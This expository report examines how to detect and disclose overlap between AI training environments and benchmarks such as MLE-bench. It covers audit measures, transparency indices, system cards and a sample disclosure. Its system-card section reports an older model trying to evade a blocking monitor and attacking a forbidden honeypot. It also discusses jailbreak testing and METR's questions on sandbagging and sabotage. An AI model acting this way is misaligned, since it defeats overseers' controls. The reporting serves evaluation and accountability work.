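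To detect rewritten test items, a person or a language model has to read both tasks and judge whether solving one would give away the other. Such items could arise by accident in the system described in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*. One of its agents studies documentation, code and bug reports to find realistic problems, and another turns them into tasks. If the first agent found a bug report that a benchmark's creators had also used, the resulting task would describe the same bug in new words. The paper reports that the data was checked against benchmarks before training.

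Comparing the project's 1,535 environments with the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 would take 136,615 judgements. An auditor could reduce this to 15,350 by using a faster measure to pick the ten nearest test tasks for each environment, but might miss a well-disguised match. The audit should also cover solutions, because the project trained its model to imitate 2,852 recorded attempts. A recording can contain the answer to a test item even when the task description looks harmless.

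The measured overlap depends heavily on the judge's instructions. A judge told to look for the same problem will not flag two competitions that pose different problems but need the same method, though one told to look for the same method may flag a large share of Kaggle competitions.

### Two competitions and one program

Suppose a training competition asks agents to find insults among online comments, and a test competition asks them to find favourable film reviews. Both are invented. Their descriptions begin:

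- Predict whether each comment insults another user.
- Predict whether each review praises the film.

Each sentence has seven different words, and they have three in common, so the Jaccard similarity is 3 / (7 + 7 − 3), or 0.27. The longest shared run is three words. If the second description began "Estimate how likely it is that a film review is positive", the similarity would fall to zero, but the task would be the same.

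An agent trained on the insult competition might write a 60-line program. The program counts the words and word pairs in each comment, gives rare ones more weight, and fits a logistic regression, a simple model that converts the weighted counts into a probability. It then checks the model on held-out comments and writes a probability for each test comment. If both competitions use the same metric, the agent can enter the second one by changing only the four lines that give the file location and the names of the text, label and identifier columns. If we treat each program as a set of lines, the two have a Jaccard similarity of 56/64, or 0.88.

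The agent has practised almost everything the test requires, although the program contains nothing about film reviews and so has leaked no answers. The table shows which checks would detect this kind of overlap and which would detect more direct kinds.

| Check | Exact copy of a test task | Test task in new words, same data | Another task from the same source | Same format, new subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
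| 13-word runs | Yes | Usually not | Only through standard phrases | No |
| Jaccard similarity of words | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| File hashes | Yes | If the files are unchanged | No | No |
| Source names | Yes | If someone recorded the source | Yes | No |
| Judgement of meaning | Yes | Usually | If the judge looks for it | If the judge looks for it |

The two competitions belong in the last column if different people built them, or in the column before it if both come from Kaggle. None of these checks is designed to detect the loosest degree of closeness, where the work is different but uses the same skills. An auditor has little reason to look for it, since the purpose of training is to build skills that carry over to different work.

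### Similarity of task structure

An auditor could describe every task by a list of features, such as the type of data, the thing to predict, the metric, the form of the submission, the kind of grader and the amount of data. The similarity of two tasks is then

Σ w_i · m_i / Σ w_i

where m_i is 1 if the tasks match on feature i and 0 if they don't, and w_i is the weight of that feature. If the insult and film competitions differ only in the amount of data, they match on five features out of six and score 0.83 with equal weights.

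Weighting all matches equally makes ordinary tasks look more similar than they are, because many competitions share a common metric and a plain table of predictions. It is better to give rare matches more weight. If a fraction q of all competitions has a feature, the auditor can weight a match on it by −log₂ q. A match on a metric that half of all competitions use then counts for 1, and a match on one that 1 in 32 use counts for 5.

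This measure needs the task descriptions and graders but no trained model. Labelling takes little compute, since a language model needs to read each task only once. Ivison and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro assign every task in seven training sets to one of nine subject areas. Hu and colleagues label their environments on 19 features, including the stage of the work and the type of fault the agent has to repair. They use the labels to keep the training set varied, but an auditor who labelled the test tasks in the same way could measure how closely the two sets match.

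SandMLE's tasks would be a good test of structural overlap measures for ML engineering, because each task keeps the structure of a seed competition but moves it to another industry. A useful measure should match each task with its seed more often than with other competitions. Such a measure is likely to miss differences in method. For example, detecting insults and detecting sarcasm are both yes-or-no questions about short texts, but word counts may work well for insults and badly for sarcasm.

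### Similarity of winning code

Comparing solutions avoids some of these errors because solutions show what a good agent has to do. The simplest method compares the text of the programs after removing comments and standardizing variable names. An auditor could use a tool like OpenAI's plagiarism checker for MLE-bench to compare training-task solutions with the top public notebooks for the test competitions.

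Before accepting a new environment generator, Hu and colleagues compare its code, specification and data with those of the generators already in their collection, and reject near-duplicates. The same check could audit overlap with benchmarks if the comparison included benchmark tasks and their solutions.

Text comparison of code still makes mistakes in both directions. Two programs can look alike because both spend 40 lines loading files, and two others can look different although they use the same method. A more direct test is to take a solution to a training task, change only the file and column names, and run it on the test task. Its carry-over is

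(s − s₀) / (s* − s₀)

where s is its score, s₀ is the score of a trivial submission and s* is the score of a strong solution written for that test. If the insult program scores 0.90 on film reviews, guessing scores 0.50 and a strong solution scores 0.94, the carry-over is 0.91.

A high value could also mean that the test is easy for any reasonable program, so the auditor should try programs from less similar training tasks too. If a program for sorting news articles by topic also reaches 0.90 after equally small changes, practice on insults gave no special advantage.

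Running a solution to each of MLE-Dojo's 150 training competitions on each of MLE-bench's 75 competitions would take 11,250 runs, or 1,875 machine hours at ten minutes per run. Most of these runs would be pointless, such as running an image program on a table of house prices. If one pair in ten has the same data type and kind of target, testing only those pairs would take about 190 hours. The auditor needs a solution to every training task, which outsiders can write for public competitions but not for a developer's private environments.

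### The gain caused by a set of environments

None of these measures shows how much a training set raised a benchmark score. To measure that, a researcher has to train one copy of a model with the environments in question and another with an equal amount of other material, then compare their scores.

Ivison and colleagues did something close to this for command-line tasks. They trained a separate copy of the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of 13 datasets, using the same method each time. Some of the results are below. Tmax is their own dataset.

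| Training set | Tasks sharing a 13-word run with Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) | Score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.5 |
| TerminalTraj | 0.5 | 15.9 |
| CLI-Gym | 0.0 | 24.6 |
| SWE-smith | 0.0 | 27.3 |
| Endless Terminals | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Tmax | 0.0 | 29.6 |

The only dataset whose wording overlapped with the benchmark made the model worse. The overlap was a fraction of a per cent, too little to expect much benefit from, so this does not prove that copied text is harmless. But overlap in wording clearly did not predict which datasets raised the score.

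SWE-smith's tasks are planted bugs in software projects, a narrower kind of work than Terminal-Bench covers, but training on them still raised the Terminal-Bench score by 6.8 points. Training on Tmax, which was built for command-line work, raised it by 9.1 points. The less similar dataset therefore produced about three quarters of Tmax's gain. The 2.3-point difference is no larger than its standard error, which reflects variation between repeated tests of the same models but leaves out chance variation between training runs.

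Even if the gap between the two datasets is reliable, it could come entirely from better-made tasks rather than closeness to the benchmark. Before Ivison and colleagues fixed faulty graders and leaked answers in their dataset, training on it gave a score of 27.3, the same as training on SWE-smith.

A measured gain depends on the training method as well as the dataset. Hu and colleagues trained a small model on the same environments with two kinds of reward, so the environments were equally close to the test in both cases. The model's average score on their test stayed at 0.25 when they rewarded only complete solutions, but rose to 0.29 when they also rewarded partial progress.

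For ML engineering, *ML-Agent* comes close to this kind of experiment. It compared training on three, six and nine tasks, which varied the amount of practice but not how closely the practice resembled the test. A researcher could use the structural measure to divide a Kaggle-style collection into tasks similar to MLE-bench and tasks unlike it, match the two groups for difficulty and quality, and train a copy of the same model on each. The researcher would then test both copies on MLE-bench and on a set of ML tasks unlike competitions. If the copy trained on the similar tasks scored higher on MLE-bench but not on the other tasks, its lead would be a direct estimate of how much similarity adds to the MLE-bench score.

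The experiment requires the model's weights, the training data and a lot of computing power. Each of Ivison and colleagues' runs took one to two days on eight machines with H100 processors, and they estimate renting the isolated computers for one run would cost about $3,150. A run of 500 steps, with eight tasks per step and 32 attempts at each task, involves 128,000 attempts. SandMLE's developers measured 196 seconds for running a program on real MLE-bench data. At that rate, even with just one program per attempt, the programs alone would take almost 7,000 machine hours. SandMLE's miniature tasks would cut that to about 500 hours, which makes several repeats practical, but the result would then apply to practice on miniature tasks.

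## What developers disclose about overlap, and what they are asked to disclose

Only a developer can compare its private training environments with a benchmark, so everyone else depends on what it discloses. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, first posted in October 2024, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked the main language models of 30 developers and found enough information about overlap for nine. Four of the nine had released their training data, which anyone can search for test items. The other five, including OpenAI for GPT-4 and Meta for Llama 3.1, had published an analysis of overlap and explained their method. Google and Anthropic were not among the nine, because Google gave too little detail for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic had published no analysis for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

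These figures concern test items that appear in the training data. A developer could truthfully report no overlap with MLE-bench after training a model on thousands of other Kaggle-style tasks. Zhang and colleagues mention that the idea could extend to overlap "at the task or domain level", but they did not score developers on it.

They also gave credit for publishing an analysis without judging its quality. OpenAI earned credit for GPT-4 and had also claimed that the model's results on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, were free of contamination. Outsiders later tested GPT-4 on Codeforces problems and found that it solved all ten from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones. The newer problems may have been harder, but the result is a good reason to ask for scores on new tasks as well as overlap figures.

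Outsiders have a few ways to look for overlap without access to the training data. Some benchmark makers put a "canary string", a unique marker, in their test files. Developers can then filter those files out, and a model that reproduces the marker was probably trained on them. Other methods check whether a model recognises the original order of the test questions. All these methods look for traces of particular files, so they can't detect practice on similar tasks.

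### From nine developers to none

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. One new question was about overlap between training and test data. No company gave an adequate answer, not even IBM, which scored 95 overall. Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI and Writer had earned credit for earlier models in the 2024 survey.

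Part of the drop may come from a stricter rule. The index requires a figure for every capability test a company reports, whereas the 2024 survey set only a minimum threshold. OpenAI, however, provided nothing to judge for its o3 model, and its entry reads "Not disclosed", according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

Companies could satisfy the index without mentioning training environments. In Stanford CRFM's example answer on overlap, an imaginary developer looks for shared runs of words and reports overlaps of 1.6 to 9 per cent with four benchmarks. Another question, about which abilities the developer specifically worked on after pretraining, comes closer to what a model practised. OpenAI got no credit for that question either. The example answer to it lists only broad abilities, such as coding and tool use, so a similar answer would not show whether a model had trained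 on Kaggle-style tasks.

### Statements in system cards

Developers also publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it before release. Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a score of 96.7 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 69.3 for its predecessor. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) points out that the exam took place after the model's training data ended, which rules out contamination. The model could still have trained extensively on older olympiad problems, which resemble the new ones.

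Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model also covers tests of automated AI research and development. New research tasks would also protect those results against leaked answers, but readers would still need to know how much the model had been trained on similar tasks.

OpenAI addresses that kind of question for some of its safety tests. On 9 September 2026, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added an explanation of how its alignment tests relate to training. These tests check, among other things, whether a model respects restrictions on its actions. OpenAI built two of them after Astra finished training. In one, a second AI system has just blocked one of the model's actions, and OpenAI checks whether the model tries to get round the block. Astra never tried, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5 per cent of attempts.

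Another test gives the model extremely hard hacking problems and plants an easier, forbidden target, called a honeypot, in the surrounding software. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4 per cent of attempts and Astra in none. OpenAI writes that it "did not construct honeypot training environments specifically to target this evaluation", but that it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions when they came up in other training tasks. Astra's training therefore covered the general behaviour that this test measures.

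The word "specifically" does not rule out honeypot tasks built for some other purpose, and outsiders cannot check the claim. The claim is still a useful template for ML benchmarks. A developer could state whether it had built or bought any training tasks with MLE-bench in mind, and what related tasks it had trained the model on.

OpenAI also describes a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. If a model does equally well on both halves, its resistance probably does not depend on patterns specific to one attacker's prompts. A developer could test an ML agent the same way by taking half of the tasks from a company that had sold the developer training environments and half from one that had not.

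Testing by an outside organisation doesn't rule out the possibility that overlap between training and test tasks raised a model's scores. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment. But if two organisations use similar tasks, training on such tasks raises the scores in both sets of tests.

### What OpenAI told METR

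METR can ask a developer about things that it cannot test itself. It introduced an "assurance checklist" for its evaluation of GPT-5, and OpenAI's answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). In November 2025 it sent OpenAI another checklist, about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for coding agents. METR published a summary of the answers:

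| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training did not make the test results misleading | OpenAI had not suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not much better than earlier ones at hiding its ability or tampering with tests | Its abilities fitted the trend expected from the computing power used, and OpenAI saw no particular reason to think its reasoning was harder to monitor |
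| METR's results agreed with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted them and had shared any methods or tools known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage OpenAI's safety or security work | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety work and kept some human oversight of security-critical functions |
| METR's upper limit for its six-month forecast was reasonable | OpenAI had shared confidential information about this |

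None of these answers is about training on tasks that resemble METR's. METR also assumed the answers were true without verifying them.

The omission makes sense because METR uses its results as a rough upper bound on real ability, and practice on similar tasks does not make that bound too low. METR cites the model's SWE-bench Verified score as evidence that the model was not hiding its ability, while noting that it expected the benchmark to be "quite similar to tasks the model will have been directly trained on". That similarity does not weaken the argument, because a model is unlikely to score far below its real ability on tasks it has practised.

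To help a company that wants to use the model for unfamiliar work, the checklist would need a question such as "How many training tasks did you build or buy to resemble METR's published tasks, and how many others have the same format?" Asking this need not delay an evaluation much. METR sent the checklist on 5 November and had answers to the most critical parts five days later.

### Laws, codes and pledges

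Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers who report results on public tests publish overlap statistics, their training data, or both. The usual overlap statistics would not show whether a model was trained on environments similar to the tests. Publishing the training data would show this, but only if the developer included the tasks and graders it used for reinforcement learning.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI published its seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) in July 2026, more than seven months after the model went on the EU market. The only dataset named in it is Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. OpenAI also writes that it and its vendors "create data to help our models improve on a wide variety of tasks", and gives professional office work as an example. The summary contains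 nothing about training environments or overlap with benchmarks, and the form for these summaries has no question about either.

A summary of this kind is poorly suited to reinforcement learning because it describes content, such as text and images, that a developer collected or generated. Even an exact count of the words in a model's training attempts would not show which tasks the model was trained on.

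OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a set of voluntary commitments. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, but mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models. The study's exchanges with companies ended in September 2025, so this is early evidence, but it gives little reason to expect signatories to disclose much about training environments because of the code.

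A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to document their training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google met the deadline, but their documentation varied in depth, according to *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* from algeriatech.news. This suggests that the law leaves developers considerable freedom in how much they reveal. The same article reports that xAI challenged the law in court, arguing in part that forced disclosure would destroy the value of its training methods.

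A pledge made in September 2026 may lead to a more direct way to check for overlap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI pledged to match it. These evaluators could examine a company's training environments only if the company let them see the training records. With access to the finished model alone, they would have to rely on the company's word, as METR did. A state law that required audits would have the same limitation unless it gave auditors access to those records.

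### A sample disclosure for MLE-bench

A useful disclosure would fit on one page. In this invented example, a developer has trained a model by reinforcement learning on 60,000 tasks, with 12 million attempts in total. It publishes this table next to the model's MLE-bench score:

| Closeness to MLE-bench | Tasks | Bought | Built in-house | Share of attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitions in MLE-bench | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
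| Other Kaggle competitions | 180 | 0 | 180 | 1.5 |
| Same format, different source | 2,400 | 1,500 | 900 | 6.5 |
| Other ML work | 1,200 | 200 | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| Everything else | 56,220 | 31,000 | 25,220 | 88.0 |

Reporting only the number of tasks would understate the amount of practice. Kaggle competitions and tasks in the same format account for 4.3 per cent of the tasks but 8 per cent of the attempts. The model attempted each of the 180 Kaggle competitions about 1,000 times, five times the average for all tasks. The purchases column also helps readers compare developers, because a seller may have supplied the same 1,500 tasks to several of them.

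The developer would need to add some facts that do not fit in the table:

- How it decided which row each task belongs in.
- How many versions of the model it tested on MLE-bench before choosing one.
- Whether the model learned from recorded attempts by an older model, which may have practised on other tasks.
- Whether it funded or built the benchmark, or had access to the test items.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows why the last item matters. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public only on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced a record score of 25.2 per cent for o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open. It also began preparing problems that OpenAI could not see and said it could not vouch for OpenAI's results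 until it had finished its own test, as Okemwa reports in *We made a mistake in not being more transparent*. Under that item, OpenAI would have to state that it created MLE-bench.

The developer would also publish results on fresh tasks and on different kinds of work, alongside its previous model's results. These figures are invented too. The competition score is the average share of human entrants the agent beats, and the request score is the share of results that engineers could use.

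| Test | Previous model (%) | New model (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench, 75 competitions | 66 | 81 | 15 ± 5 |
| 40 fresh competitions | 61 | 67 | 6 ± 6 |
| 100 requests from the company's engineers | 41 | 44 | 3 ± 9 |

The margins for the competitions assume that the difference between the two models varies by 20 points from one competition to the next. The margins for the requests assume that one model succeeds and the other fails on 21 of the 100.

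Together, the tables show that the developer kept the test competitions out of training but gave the model plenty of practice at the format. The gain was 9 points larger on MLE-bench than on fresh competitions, give or take about 8 points, so some of the MLE-bench gain probably depends on the particular competitions in the benchmark, though the tables do not show why. The gain on the engineers' requests could easily be zero, so a customer with similar work has reason to try the new model before paying more for it.

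### Secrecy, contracts and cost

A developer could object that the first table would show competitors what it is working on. The reaction to Meta's investment in Scale AI showed that this concern is reasonable, but the developer could publish ranges instead, such as 1,000 to 3,000 tasks and 5 to 10 per cent of attempts. Readers could still see whether the model had practised the format a little or a lot. The ranges in the EU form are too wide to copy. For text, the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

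Contracts with sellers are a weaker objection, because the table does not name sellers or describe their products. If a contract forbids even a count of purchased tasks, the developer can combine the two columns and mention the restriction. Wan and colleagues generally give a company credit when a contract prevents disclosure, if the company is clear about the obligation. This rule is fair to companies with old contracts, but applied to overlap, it would let a company earn the point while readers learned nothing about its training. Developers could ask for permission to publish totals when they sign new contracts.

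The analysis itself is cheap. If a task's description and grader average 5,000 tokens, a language model would have to read 300 million tokens to sort all 60,000 tasks, which would cost $1,500 at an assumed price of $5 per million. Checking 600 of the labels by hand, at ten minutes each, would take 100 hours. Running both models once on each of the 40 fresh competitions, at 24 hours per attempt, would take 1,920 machine hours. Keeping good records may be more expensive than any of these steps. Zhang and colleagues note that training has many stages and that developers may not have documented them well, even internally.

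Incentives are probably a bigger obstacle than cost. Zhang and colleagues tried to persuade developers to calculate overlap using the same benchmarks and programs. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few others did. The researchers attributed this to a lack of incentives for openness. If only one developer publishes its table, it may look worse than a rival that trained on just as many similar tasks but disclosed nothing. A shared reporting date or a legal requirement to report would reduce this disadvantage.

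Confidential third-party review would address most of the concern about secrecy. METR's work with OpenAI shows that developers will share sensitive information on these terms. OpenAI gave METR confidential information relevant to its forecast, and METR published only the conclusion that its upper limit of 20 hours was justified.

The same evaluation also shows the limits of such a review. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result and that checking for confidential details is reasonable. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

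A review of training environments would need better terms. The reviewer should be free to publish the ranges and to state whether the records supported them. The developer could remove confidential details but not change the findings. The reviewer would also need to check that the developer's list of tasks is complete, which is possible without reading all the training data. The reviewer could pick 300 attempts at random from the training logs and look up each task on the list. If 1 per cent of all attempts came from tasks missing from the list, the sample would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The check could miss a smaller omission, and it would work only if the logs were complete.

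Scores on fresh tasks need much less protection because they reveal little about how the developer trained the model. A developer that refuses any review of its environments could still publish these scores, and outside evaluators could run the same tests once the model is publicly available.
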